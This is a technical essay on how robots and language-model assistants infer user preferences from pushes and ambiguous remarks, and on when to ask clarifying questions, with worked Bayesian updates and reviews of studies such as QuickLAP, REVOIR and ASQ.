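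A second call to the model returns two numbers for every feature: a proposed shift s in its weight, and a confidence c between 0 and 1 in that shift. QuickLAP treats s as a noisy measurement of the change that the user wants, and converts the confidence into the variance v of the noise. If we take the confidence scale in the published settings, 1.2, as the constant in this formula,

v = 1.2² × (1 − c)² / (0.001 + c)²

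The mask determines the prior on each weight, which is a Gaussian centred on the weight's current estimate. Its variance V is 1 if the mask marks the feature and 0.000001 if it doesn't, so the weights of marked features can change freely and the rest stay almost fixed.

QuickLAP then looks for the most probable new weight. Let δ be the change from the old one. The logarithm of the posterior has three terms that depend on δ: Δ × δ from the push, −δ²/(2V) from the prior, and −(s − δ)²/(2v) from the words. The total is highest where its slope is zero:

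Δ − δ/V + (s − δ)/v = 0

Solving for δ gives the update:

δ = (v × Δ + s) / (v/V + 1)

This takes a handful of multiplications per feature, and no sampling or search.

### One update with the published settings

At a confidence of 0.5, v is 1.43. The weight of a marked feature then changes by 0.59 of the physical change Δ plus 0.41 of the proposed shift. If the laptop has a Δ of 0.5 and a proposed shift of 2, its weight rises by 0.29 + 0.82, or about 1.12. The table shows how these fractions change with the confidence.

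| Confidence | Share of the physical change | Share of the proposed shift | Change in the laptop's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1.97 |

If the mask leaves out a feature, that feature's weight changes by only about a millionth of each signal. For example, if the mask includes only the laptop, the vase's weight rises by 0.000002, even though the user also pushed the arm away from the vase.

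QuickLAP can therefore represent uncertainty about how much to change a weight, but not about which object the user meant. If it is unclear how strongly the user feels, the language model can lower the confidence, and the update will rely more on the push. But lowering the confidence doesn't help when the object is unclear, because even at 0.1 the laptop's weight rises by 0.51 and the vase's stays the same. The model can mark both objects, but both weights then rise by more than 1.

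QuickLAP's original prior averages over masks, which could have represented that uncertainty, but QuickLAP drops the average once the language model returns a single mask.

To keep updates stable, QuickLAP caps the shift inferred from the user's words at five times the physical change in the same feature. If the user pushes the arm away from the laptop and adds "and mind the vase", but the push didn't alter the distance to the vase, the cap is zero and the vase's weight can't change. QuickLAP also carries no variance from one correction to the next. A marked feature starts each correction with a variance of 1, so the learner never becomes more certain of a weight, and it has no record of earlier remarks to reinterpret.

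A very high confidence can also move a feature that the mask leaves out. At a confidence of 0.999, v is about as small as the prior variance of an unmarked feature, so the feature moves by 41% of the proposed shift. This should be rare, because the language model would have to leave a feature out of the mask and then propose, with near certainty, to change its weight. Capping the confidence at 0.95 would rule it out.

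### Does the push count twice?

The push affects the update directly through Δ. The language model also receives Δ as input, both when it chooses the mask and when it proposes the shift.

Showing the push to the language model is valid in itself, because the likelihood of a push and a remark together is the probability of the push times the probability of the remark given the push. The second factor can depend on the push, but it should measure only what the words add. A language model that is given both the push and the remark, and asked how much the weight should change, will probably base its best guess on both. QuickLAP then averages this guess with the push as if the two were independent.

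"AHH!", one of the simulated remarks in the robot-arm experiments, gives almost no information about the size of the preference, so the model has to infer the shift from the push. If it returns 0.5, the same as Δ, the weight rises by 0.5, as it would from the push alone. That estimate is right, but a learner that tracked its variance would now have too small a variance. If the model instead infers from the hard push that the person cares a great deal, and returns 2, the weight rises by 1.12, and more than half of that rise comes from counting the same push twice.

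The prompt describes the weights it shows the model as those "after a Physical Intervention Update", but the formula measures the shift from the weights before the push. If the model's target for the laptop's weight is 3 and the push has already moved it from 0 to 0.5, the model will propose a shift of 2.5. The formula will then aim for a weight of 2.5 instead of 3, so in this case the push makes the update too small.

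Abi Nader and colleagues discuss double-counting in connection with the mask. They considered using the mask to switch parts of the likelihood on and off, but put it in the prior instead. They reason that people decide which features matter before they intervene, so the mask describes the situation before the correction. Keeping it out of the likelihood also means that it acts only once. This makes sense if the learner knows the mask in advance. In QuickLAP, though, the language model infers the mask from the remark and the push, so the prior already contains some of the evidence that the likelihood adds.

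Hiding the push from the model isn't a good solution either. When Abi Nader and colleagues tried it, errors rose considerably, because remarks like "Careful!" or "Stay away!" are too vague to interpret without knowing what the user just did. A better compromise would be to show the model the push when it is inferring which object the user meant, and hide it when it is inferring how strongly the user feels.

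A learner that keeps several readings can make the same mistake with their probabilities. Suppose the language model is given the push and correctly puts the laptop at 82%. If the learner then multiplies by the probability of the push under each reading, it counts the push twice and arrives at 93%. The learner should either give the model the push and take its 82% as final, or give it only the remark and the scene and do the multiplication itself.

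### Keeping every mask

It would not take much to keep the average that QuickLAP discards. With m for a mask,

p(w | u, push, x) = Σ_m p(m | u, push, x) × p(w | m, u, push, x)

The learner runs the update once for each mask and weights the results by the masks' probabilities. With the push and the numbers above, a confidence of 0.5, and a proposed shift of 2 for whichever object the user meant, the changes are:

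| Mask | Change for the laptop | Change for the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop only | 1.12 | 0.00 |
| Vase only | 0.00 | 1.06 |
| Both | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Average, with 60% on laptop only and 40% on vase only | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The learner should also store the mixture, or at least its mean and covariance, so that a later remark can still change how it interprets this one. This requires a realistic variance for each weight instead of the one millionth that QuickLAP uses. If the user meant the laptop, they have told the learner nothing new about the vase, so the learner should remain as uncertain about the vase as it was before.

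The six driving features allow 64 masks, and a computer can run all 64 updates in far less time than the two calls to the language model, which take between 0.4 and 1.5 seconds each. The second call already returns a proposed shift for every feature, marked or not. The method still lacks a probability for each mask, and such probabilities are difficult to calibrate.

A partial fix that takes less work is to use fractions in the mask. QuickLAP's prompt restricts the mask to zeros and ones, but its formula accepts any number in between. If the mask has 0.6 for the laptop and 0.4 for the vase, their weights rise by 0.80 and 0.56. These increases are larger than the correct averages, 0.67 and 0.42, but closer to them than those from any mask of zeros and ones.

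### Habits that persist across remarks

So far the learner has interpreted each remark with the same assumptions about how people talk, but people's habits differ. One user says "that" for whatever is nearest the cup, while another means the thing they have just been talking about. If the learner works out a user's habits, it can interpret later remarks better, and may need to reinterpret earlier ones.

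Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, study the general form of this problem. They call the habit a teaching strategy, which is how a person's actions depend on what they want to convey. In their opening example, a car slows down in front of a self-driving car. The driver may be showing that this is a place to slow down, or inviting the self-driving car to overtake.

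They compare three ways to get the probability of an action u from a person with weights w. With h for the habit, a learner with a fixed strategy assumes one habit, h₀, for everybody:

p(u | w, x) = p(u | w, x, h₀)

An averaging learner sums over the possible habits, with probabilities that it sets at the start and never changes:

p(u | w, x) = Σ_h p(u | w, x, h) × p₀(h)

A joint learner also sums over the habits, but updates their probabilities after every interaction t:

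p(u | w, x) = Σ_h p(u | w, x, h) × p_t(h | w)

The last factor depends on w because the same history can suggest different habits under different weights. For example, three vague remarks may suggest that the user tends to refer to the last thing mentioned if they care about the laptop, but to the nearest thing if they care about the vase. The fixed and averaging formulas are special cases of the joint formula in which the probabilities of the habits never change.

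In the desk example, a user with the "nearest" habit means the nearest object 90% of the time, and a user with the "last mentioned" habit means the last object mentioned 90% of the time. The table shows the probability that each learner gives to the nearest object in scenes where these two objects are different. The user here has the "nearest" habit and clarifies each remark afterwards.

| Learner | First "that" | After one clarified remark | After two |
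|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, assumes "last mentioned" | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Averaging, 50–50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Joint, starts at 50–50 | 50% | 82% | 89% |

The user can clarify a remark with a push instead of words. A push that raises the probability of a reading from 60% to 82% also changes the probabilities of the habits, but by less.

Including the habit in the model partly repairs the assumption that remarks are independent given the weights, because they now only need to be independent given both the weights and the habit. For ten remarks with three readings each, allowing three possible habits raises the number of terms for each candidate set of weights from 30 to 90, which is still manageable.

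Losey and O'Malley first test the three formulas on a robot that sorts screws into short and long. The user indicates one short screw, and the robot has to guess the boundary. Some simulated users choose the short screw nearest the boundary, and others choose any short screw at random. If the lengths run from one to ten and the user picks a screw of length four, a robot that assumes the user chose the screw nearest the boundary finds a boundary of four about seven times as likely as a boundary of eight, compared with less than twice as likely for a robot that assumes a random choice.

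Over 100,000 simulated users, the joint learner made fewer sorting errors than every other method except an ideal robot that was given each user's habit. On the first interaction it did exactly as well as the averaging learner, because it had not yet learned anything about the habit. The most useful result is that the joint learner recovered from a wrong prior. When 90% of users chose the screw nearest the boundary but the robot's prior treated the two habits as equally common, averaging did worse than simply assuming the common habit, while the joint learner approached the ideal robot's performance after a few rounds.

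A second simulation is closer to reward learning. The users demonstrate how to move around a grid of 64 squares, whose rewards depend on 4, 8 or 16 features. Their habits vary continuously, from favouring squares with low reward to favouring squares with high reward. The joint learner lost less reward than robots that assumed either extreme, for every number of features and every level of user randomness. It also continued to perform well when some of the users' moves were completely random, which none of its models allowed for.

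The comparison favours the joint learner more than it appears to. Habit values range from −1 to +1, where 0 is the ordinary Boltzmann model that most systems would use. The fixed robots assumed −1 or +1, never 0, and the grid simulation has no averaging learner. The comparison therefore shows that an extreme assumption hurts performance, but it gives little evidence of the gain over a sensible default. The joint learner also had trouble telling some habits apart, because nearly optimal users with different positive values gave almost the same demonstrations. This did little harm, since habits that produce the same behaviour mostly lead to the same conclusions about the reward.

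All the users were simulated, and their habits never changed. Real users adapt, and someone who notices that the robot always takes "that" to mean the nearest object may start to use the word that way. Losey and O'Malley suggest giving older evidence less weight or modelling the change of habit directly, but test neither.

### Learning what the signals mean from scratch

In the extreme case, the learner doesn't know what any of the user's signals mean. Grizou, in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, compares this to learning chess from someone who speaks only French, when you know neither chess nor French. Usually, the user first goes through a calibration phase, giving known signals for known situations before the task starts. Researchers have found that this phase can often be skipped.

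In *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (2011), a robot started with a few signs it already understood and learned new ones while working out the task. *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions* (2013) started without known signs. The robot heard spoken words that might mean "good", "bad", "left" or "right", and in simulation it learned their meanings and the task together. It could then reuse the words for new tasks. Extra unknown words helped even when the robot already knew some others.

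In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues describe how a robot can identify a task without being told what the user's signals mean. The robot has a list of candidate tasks and labels every past signal as each task implies. For example, if the goal was the top left corner, the signal after a move to the left must have meant "correct". For each task, it then trains a classifier on all the signals but one and tests whether the classifier predicts the label of the one left out. Prediction should work better under the true task, where similar signals get the same label, than under a wrong task, where the labels are jumbled. The robot keeps comparing the candidates until one is clearly ahead.

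Their smallest example shows how two readings can fit the same signals equally well. The robot moves around a T-shaped world of seven squares and knows that the goal is at the left or right end of the bar. After each move the user signals "correct" or "incorrect", but the robot doesn't know which signal is which. If it moves only left and right along the bar, it can't learn anything, because the signal after a left move could mean "correct" with the goal on the left or "incorrect" with the goal on the right. If it moves only up and down the stem, it learns what the signals mean, because both goals require it to go up, but it doesn't learn where the goal is. It needs both kinds of movement to find the goal.

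The laptop and vase that stand side by side pose the same problem, but here the robot can act to reduce the ambiguity. Grizou and colleagues have their robot choose moves for which the expected signals differ between candidate tasks. A robot that only pursued the most likely task rarely gathered evidence that could show it was wrong, which is a good argument against acting on the most likely interpretation alone. Given two equally good paths, the desk robot could likewise pick the one that passes close to only one of the objects.

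They tested the method on recordings of brain activity from people who watched a device move correctly or incorrectly. The goal was one of 25 squares on a grid. In every group of recordings, the first task the method settled on was always correct. Classifiers trained on 200 to 400 labelled examples, then left unchanged, got the first task right between 23% and 76% of the time, depending on signal quality. The method's weakness is speed. With very noisy artificial signals, it couldn't reach a decision within 500 steps.

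Grizou and colleagues considered computing the full joint posterior over tasks and meanings, but it has no simple formula. Instead, they found the best-fitting set of meanings under each task and kept all the tasks. This works if the list of tasks includes the true one, which Grizou's thesis, *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, also assumes.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, start with more information. Their robot can already tell how well it is doing, from a reward function or from a user who signals right or wrong, and it learns the meaning of gestures that tell it what to do next. Each gesture has a probability for each possible action. When an action goes well, the robot raises that action's probability in the current situation, and raises it by the same amount for the gesture it saw there. If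 the user makes the same gesture in ten situations, the robot combines the evidence from all ten and can then use the gesture in situations it has not mastered. It follows either the gesture or its own experience, whichever is more decisive.

The most instructive result for the desk is a failure that can occur when two actions are equally good and the robot has learned one while the user is signalling the other. If the arm can pass the vase on either side and has got used to the right, it may conclude that a gesture to the left means "go right". The task succeeds either way, so success doesn't determine what the user meant. The approach is also of limited use when the reward is what the robot is trying to learn.

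### Acting on one reading without forgetting the other

*Learning Plans by Acquiring Grounded Linguistic Meanings from Corrections* (Appelgren and Lascarides, 2019) studies an agent that learns from ambiguous corrections. The agent stacks coloured blocks into a tower and doesn't know the names of the colours. When it breaks a rule, the teacher says, for instance, "No, put red blocks on blue blocks." This could mean that every red block must sit on a blue one, or that every blue block must have a red one on top. Stress would settle the meaning in speech, as in "put RED blocks on blue blocks", but the agent receives only text.

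It relies on the fact that a correction must be about something that went wrong. Suppose the teacher points at the tower after the agent has placed a block. If the teacher means that red blocks must sit on blue ones, the top block is red and the one below isn't blue. If the teacher means that blue blocks must have red ones on top, the lower block is blue and the top one isn't red.

Suppose the agent thinks the top block is 70% likely to be red and the lower one 40% likely to be blue. The first rule gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the second 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, so the first is 78% likely. The correction also makes the agent 78% sure that the top block is red, because the block must be red if the agent broke the first rule and some other colour if it broke the second.

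The same principle would help the desk robot. If the arm is already far from the laptop, "Keep away from that" is unlikely to refer to the laptop, whatever the user thinks of laptops in general.

The blocks agent plans its next move using the most likely combination of rules, but it also keeps the probabilities and updates them at the next correction. If the other rule becomes more likely, the agent removes the old one from its goal. QuickLAP stores nothing that would let it revise its choice this way. A desk robot that has to choose a path can do the same as the blocks agent, driving as if "that" meant the laptop while storing the 60% probability of that reading.

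In four simulated problems of 50 towers each, the agent made fewer mistakes than one that used only the "no" and the pointing. The difference was largest when three rules all mentioned red, because a colour name learned from one rule helped with the others. The simulated teacher never made an error, and the agent knew in advance exactly when the teacher would step in and where it would point.

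## Deciding when to ask for confirmation

Before it moves, the robot can ask, "Do you mean the laptop?" instead of waiting for a push or another remark. The question interrupts the user, so the robot should ask only when the value of asking outweighs the interruption. The value of asking is the reward the robot expects if it hears the answer first, minus the reward it expects if it moves straight away.

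### What an answer is worth

After "Keep away from that", the learner assigns a 60% probability to the laptop and 40% to the vase, and its mean weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the arm has three possible paths. The path right past the vase stays one unit away from the laptop, so its expected reward is 0.6. The path right past the laptop stays one unit away from the vase, so its expected reward is 0.4. A detour stays one unit away from both objects, and its expected reward is 1 minus the penalty for the extra time.

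If the detour's time penalty is 0.5, the detour is worth 0.5, and the best choice without asking is to pass the vase, which is worth 0.6. A clear answer would change the mean weights to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and either way one of the short paths would be worth 1, so the value of asking is 0.4. If the time penalty is 0.1, the detour is worth 0.9 and asking adds only 0.1, even though the learner is just as uncertain. With two readings, the value of asking is the smaller of the time penalty and the probability of the less likely reading.

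The builder has to put the penalty for asking a question on the same scale, for instance by finding out how long a detour users would accept to avoid an interruption. If the penalty for a question is 0.15, the robot should ask when the penalty for the detour is 0.5, and take the detour when it is 0.1.

Answers can be wrong because the robot mishears or the user has forgotten what "that" was. Suppose 90% of answers are right. An answer of "the laptop" is then 93% likely to be right, and "the vase" 86%. With the low-reward detour, the robot follows either answer and its expected reward is 0.9, so the value of asking falls from 0.4 to 0.3. With the high-reward detour, it follows "the laptop" but takes the detour after "the vase", because the detour's reward of 0.9 is higher than the 0.86 expected from following the answer. Its expected reward is then 0.918, and the value of asking falls from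 0.1 to about 0.02.

Even an unreliable answer can't lower the expected reward, as long as the learner's probabilities are right and it allows for errors in the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this old result. If we plot the expected reward of the best path against the probability of the laptop, we get a V with a flat bottom where the detour is best. An answer moves the probability up or down, but the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the original. Because of the curve's shape, the same weighted average of its heights at the new probabilities is never below its height at the original one.

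The robot can only compute the value of asking from the probabilities it has. If a badly calibrated language model assigns the laptop a probability of 95% when the right figure is 60%, the computed value of asking is at most 0.05. The robot then doesn't ask, even though an answer would have been worth 0.4.

### Confidence thresholds and information gain

Many systems use simpler rules. The robot may ask whenever the probability of the most likely reading falls below a confidence threshold, or whenever the expected information gain, the amount of uncertainty the answer should remove, is high enough. Uncertainty is usually measured as entropy, in bits. Two equally likely readings have an entropy of 1 bit, and a 60–40 split has 0.97 bits.

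With two readings and reliable answers, these two rules are the same, because the entropy depends only on the probability of the more likely reading. A threshold of 85% corresponds to an information gain of 0.61 bits. The table compares both rules with the value of asking, again assuming a penalty of 0.15 per question.

| Situation | Leading reading | Information gain | Threshold rule | Value of asking | Value rule |
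|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour costs 0.5 | 60% | 0.97 bits | Ask | 0.40 | Ask |
| Detour costs 0.1 | 60% | 0.97 bits | Ask | 0.10 | Take the detour |
| Laptop and vase side by side | 60% | 0.97 bits | Ask | 0.00 | Avoid both |
| No detour, mistakes ten times as costly | 90% | 0.47 bits | Act | 1.00 | Ask |

The threshold rule gets only the top row right. It ignores the available paths and how bad a mistake would be, so it treats the first three rows the same.

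A threshold works well when the penalties and available detours stay the same. If a mistake always has a penalty of 1, a question always has a penalty of 0.15, and there is never a low-penalty detour, the best threshold for two readings is exactly 85%. If the penalty for a mistake is ten times as large, the best threshold is 98.5%. A robot that does one job in one place could therefore use a tuned threshold, but a household robot that carries both coffee and cushions would need several.

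Once the robot has decided to ask, information gain is a reasonable way to choose between questions of similar length, provided each reading calls for a different path. A builder can bring it closer to the value of asking by first merging readings that lead to the same behaviour. *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) does this for ambiguous database requests. It generates many candidate queries and groups those that do the same thing, because the user doesn't care which of two equivalent queries runs. In the desk example, merging would reduce the information gain to zero when the objects stand side by side, but it wouldn't help with the short detour.

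### Answers that the robot will use again

So far we have counted the answer's effect on only one movement, but the robot will keep the weights for later movements. If it carries coffee across the same desk 20 times, and each time the answer saves it a detour that lowers its reward by 0.1, the answer is worth 2.0 in total and the robot should clearly ask.

This overstates the value, because a later push or remark may settle the question anyway. Suppose the value per movement is v, and each movement has a probability r of revealing what the user meant. Over n movements the value of asking is

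v × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ] / r

With v = 0.1, r = 0.2 and n = 20, this gives 0.49 instead of 2.0. Even two movements are enough to justify a question with a penalty of 0.15, since their total is 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18.

If the robot doesn't know what it will be doing later, the builder could use the expected drop in the error of the weights, from 1.98 to 1.50 in the 60–40 case. Much like information gain, this measure ignores paths and depends only on the probabilities and the size of the shift. A rule based on uncertainty therefore makes more sense for a robot that will use the weights in many unknown situations than for one about to make a single movement.

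The robot can also postpone the question. While the laptop and the vase stand side by side, the answer would not change what the robot does, so it could wait until someone moves the vase. But by then the user may have forgotten the remark. Asking at a quiet moment on the same day seems a sensible compromise.

### When the user can correct the robot instead

If a mistake is easy to reverse, the robot can act and let the user correct it. Suppose the arm starts to move past the vase, and a user who meant the vase pushes the arm away, which carries a penalty of 0.3. The robot is wrong with probability 0.4, so the expected penalty for acting is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Asking a question always carries a penalty of 0.15, so acting is slightly better. This approach doesn't work if the correction would come too late, as when coffee has already reached the keyboard.

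Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include corrections in REVOIR, a procedure that decides whether a language-model assistant should ask or act. REVOIR starts with a belief about what the user intends. To form this belief, a language model proposes a small set of possible intentions, five in one experiment, and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then rescales the scores into probabilities. The researchers avoided token probabilities because these often change with irrelevant details such as typos and text length.

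The language model then writes several candidate questions. For each question, it simulates a user with each possible intention and writes that user's answer. REVOIR updates the belief after each simulated answer, has the model choose a response, and scores that response against the possible intentions. The value of asking is the average score minus a penalty for the question and the answer. REVOIR computes the value of acting in the same way, including what it would gain from a correction, and asks only if asking has the higher value. In the question-answering experiment, it sets the probability of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely intention, which would be 40% in the desk example.

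One of the two experiments used ADAPT, a simulated household in which an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With profiles of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences for the users in those profiles and 56.0% for new users. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44%, and REVOIR asked about a fifth as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy that always asks by about 6 points. Without the example profiles, it reached about 50%, roughly the same as that policy, with one eleventh as many questions, so its lead probably came from the examples. The experiment is a weak test of how REVOIR weighs the penalty for asking, because each question lowered the score by only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earned 1.

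The other experiment used ambiguous factual questions, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The simulated user could correct the assistant's answer in some cases but not in others. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The information-gain version is the same system with the goal of reducing uncertainty, and the entropy-threshold method has the assistant ask questions until its belief is concentrated enough.

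| Method | Questions, final answer | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, small word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, large word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 | 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, small word budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, large word budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 | 1.67 | 0.556 |
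| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |

The word budget is how much the user will read and write without penalty, so a larger budget reduces the penalty for asking questions. When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR asked about half as many questions as when the user could not, because it calculated that asking first was often no better than answering and waiting for a correction. It also scored slightly higher. The other methods in the table asked about as many questions as before, or more. The scores differ much less than the numbers of questions. Answering without asking scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the correct answer and paraphrased it scored 0.619.

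In question answering, the equivalent of a detour is an answer that covers several meanings. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. With some reasoning allowed, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalize long answers of this kind. Whether this is a good solution depends on how much the user minds reading the list, just as the best path depends on how much the user minds the extra time.

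All users in these experiments were language models. Nine people reviewed 89 of the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer and agreed with 72. But they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users would probably correct the assistant less often. An assistant that relies on corrections would then miss some of its mistakes.

### Stakes, information and the cost of a question

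Dong, Hu and colleagues tested a similar rule with explicit stakes in *Value of Information* (January 2026). An agent asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point or diagnose one of 15 medical conditions for 10 points, with the same penalty per question in both games. It also chose flights for users from Lin and colleagues' data and shopped from a vague request. The agent's language model gave a probability for each possibility and re-estimated the probabilities after each simulated answer. The agent then asked the question with the highest value minus penalty, or acted if no question was worth its penalty.

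The researchers compared the value rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and using confidence thresholds, and they tried several settings of the adjustable rules. The value rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one pair of games, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it stopped after eight questions in the animal game, when the model was 55% confident and already had the right animal. A 90% threshold would have continued to the seventeenth question. In the diagnosis game, the same threshold would have stopped after the ninth question with the wrong diagnosis, while the value rule continued to the thirteenth.

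The value rule did less well when questions had a high cost. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cost of 0.10 per question, it earned 1.38 points, while a tuned threshold earned 2.28. At a cost of 0.20, the value rule earned −0.96 and never asking earned 0. A value rule with correct probabilities can't do worse on average than never asking, so the model must have overestimated the benefit of asking.

In the flight task, GPT-4.1 seems to have made the opposite mistake. When questions cost 0.05, the value rule earned 0.25 after costs, compared with 0.22 for the best baseline. When the researchers ran the rule as if questions cost only 0.01, it asked more and earned 0.28 at the true cost. The rule has no threshold to tune, but it depends on the model's probabilities being accurate.

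Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to ask good questions instead of computing their value each time. Their 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier watches another agent handle customer-service requests in the τ-Bench benchmark and can ask the user a question after each step. In training, its reward is how much the user's answer raises the probability that the model assigns to the text of the user's true goal. Not asking earns zero, and a question that lowers this probability earns a negative reward. The simulated user reveals details only when a question is specific, because otherwise vague questions would earn rewards too.

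Across five different agents, the clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking about 1.2 questions per task. An untrained model more than four times its size asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered success slightly, to 23.0%. At least one agent had little to gain from clarification. It succeeded 15.4% of the time without questions, 17.8% with the clarifier, and only 18% when given the user's full goal from the start.

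This seems to conflict with Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' finding that aiming for information gain leads to many more questions and similar or slightly lower scores. However, Deng and colleagues measure information about the goal that decides whether the task succeeds, so nearly everything their clarifier learns is useful, but on the desk the robot can learn which object the user meant and still take the same path. The clarifier also isn't penalized for taking up the user's time, and Deng and colleagues didn't compare it with a value rule.

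Deng and colleagues also found that as they raised the limit on questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. In theory, extra answers can't reduce success, but the researchers suggest that a long conversation distracts the agent. That would be a limitation of language models that reread the whole exchange. A learner that uses each answer only to update its probabilities over the readings shouldn't have this problem, though too many questions would still annoy the user.

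In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) hid up to 15 details from each of a set of detailed image descriptions and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to recover them by asking a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details in the model's final description. When allowed as many questions as there were hidden details, the trained model recovered 78.2% of them and the untrained model 27.7%. Without any questions, they recovered about 14% and 15% respectively, so the training improved the model's questions rather than its guessing.

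Training had not taught the models when to stop asking questions. When they could decide for themselves, they stopped too early in most conditions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less, probably because they always asked a fixed number of questions in training unless the user ran out of patience. Dong and colleagues' agent asked too many questions when they were heavily penalized, while Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini asked almost none when it had more than a little time to reason. Language models therefore don't have a consistent bias toward asking too much or too little that a builder could correct in advance.

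In the preregistered study, 76 people completed 456 rounds in which they described a picture so that an image generator could reproduce it. The assistant asked questions until the participant chose to stop. With the trained model, people gave 2.81 answers per round on average, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and the final images were closer to the originals, but its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer.

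Whether the training reduced the user's burden depends on how burden is measured. Users gave 43% fewer answers, but the dialogue contained 37% more words, and each round took 18% less time. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues penalize each word, so the training could count as an improvement under one rule but not the other. Time seems the better measure for a desk robot, because its alternative to asking is a detour, which also takes time.

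The participants decided when the questions ended, so this study tests the quality of the questions. In the other three studies, the systems decided when to ask, but the users were simulated. None of the four studies shows how well a system decides when to interrupt a real person.

### Naming the candidates

The simplest question names one candidate, as in "Do you mean the laptop?" Suppose "that" is 50% likely to be the laptop, 30% the vase and 20% a lamp, and a detour around all three reduces the reward by 0.15. If the answer is yes, one short path is worth 1. If it is no, the detour is still the best choice, at 0.85. Asking therefore raises the expected reward by 0.075. If each question reduces the reward by 0.08, a robot that looks only one question ahead won't ask.

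That decision is wrong, because a second question is worth asking if the answer to the first is no. "Then do you mean the vase?" would settle which object is meant and be worth 0.15, or 0.07 after its cost. There is a 50% chance of reaching this point, and including that gain makes the first question worth 0.11. REVOIR and Dong and colleagues' rule both look only one question ahead, so they can make this mistake. A single question that names all three objects avoids it, since it is worth 0.15 without a follow-up.

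If the list gets much longer, it will take more effort than the detour. Chan and colleagues avoid long lists by asking about one distinguishing property at a time. Their system groups similar interpretations, finds the features that characterize each group, and asks about the feature with the highest expected information gain. On a crowded desk, the answer to "Do you mean the electronics?" could rule out half the objects. In a study with 12 participants, the system helped people notice interpretations of their own requests that they hadn't considered. For example, a user who says "that" may not have decided whether it includes the phone next to the laptop.

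### Showing two behaviours

The robot can also show the user two paths and ask which is better. With the earlier paths A and B, the answer gives the same evidence as a push about which of the two objects the user meant. If the user chooses A, which stays further from the laptop, the probability that they meant the laptop rises from 60% to 82%.

A name would tell the robot more about what "that" meant. For the next movement, however, the user's choice between two paths is worth about 0.46 when the detour penalty is 0.5, slightly more than the 0.40 from a clear answer. If the user confirms that "that" was the laptop, the robot still knows nothing about how much they care about the vase. Their choice of path also gives evidence about this, because it depends on the difference between the two weights.

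Naming the object is therefore better for learning what the user's words refer to, and comparing paths can be better for deciding what to do now. Comparisons take longer because the user has to watch or imagine both paths.

### Explaining which feature is in doubt

The third kind of question tells the user what the robot is unsure about and asks them to teach it. Merker, Walker and Bobu have studied this in two papers, in which the robot's uncertainty comes from demonstrations, not from an ambiguous remark.

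*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker et al., May 2026) presents ASQ, a method for finding features a teacher may have neglected. When a teacher pays attention to a feature, such as whether a cup is upright, it varies little across demonstrations. ASQ compares each feature's variance with the variances of simulated teachers who did or did not attend to that feature, and computes a probability for every possible set of neglected features. A language model leaves out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

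Twelve people tested the requests for help with a real robot arm. The robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would currently take, or named the feature it was unsure about. The learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale when the robot named the feature, but dropped by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it showed its path. People who had only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it needed help with.

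Most of this gain came from how the learner used the new demonstrations. After an explanation, it can assume that the teacher concentrated on the named feature, so it relies on the new demonstrations for that feature and on the old ones for the rest. When the researchers removed this weighting, the reward after explanations fell by 0.017. When they applied it in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still justifies the weighting, because without an explanation the learner can't know what the teacher was attending to. Explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload, and equal numbers of people preferred the explanation and watching the robot's path.

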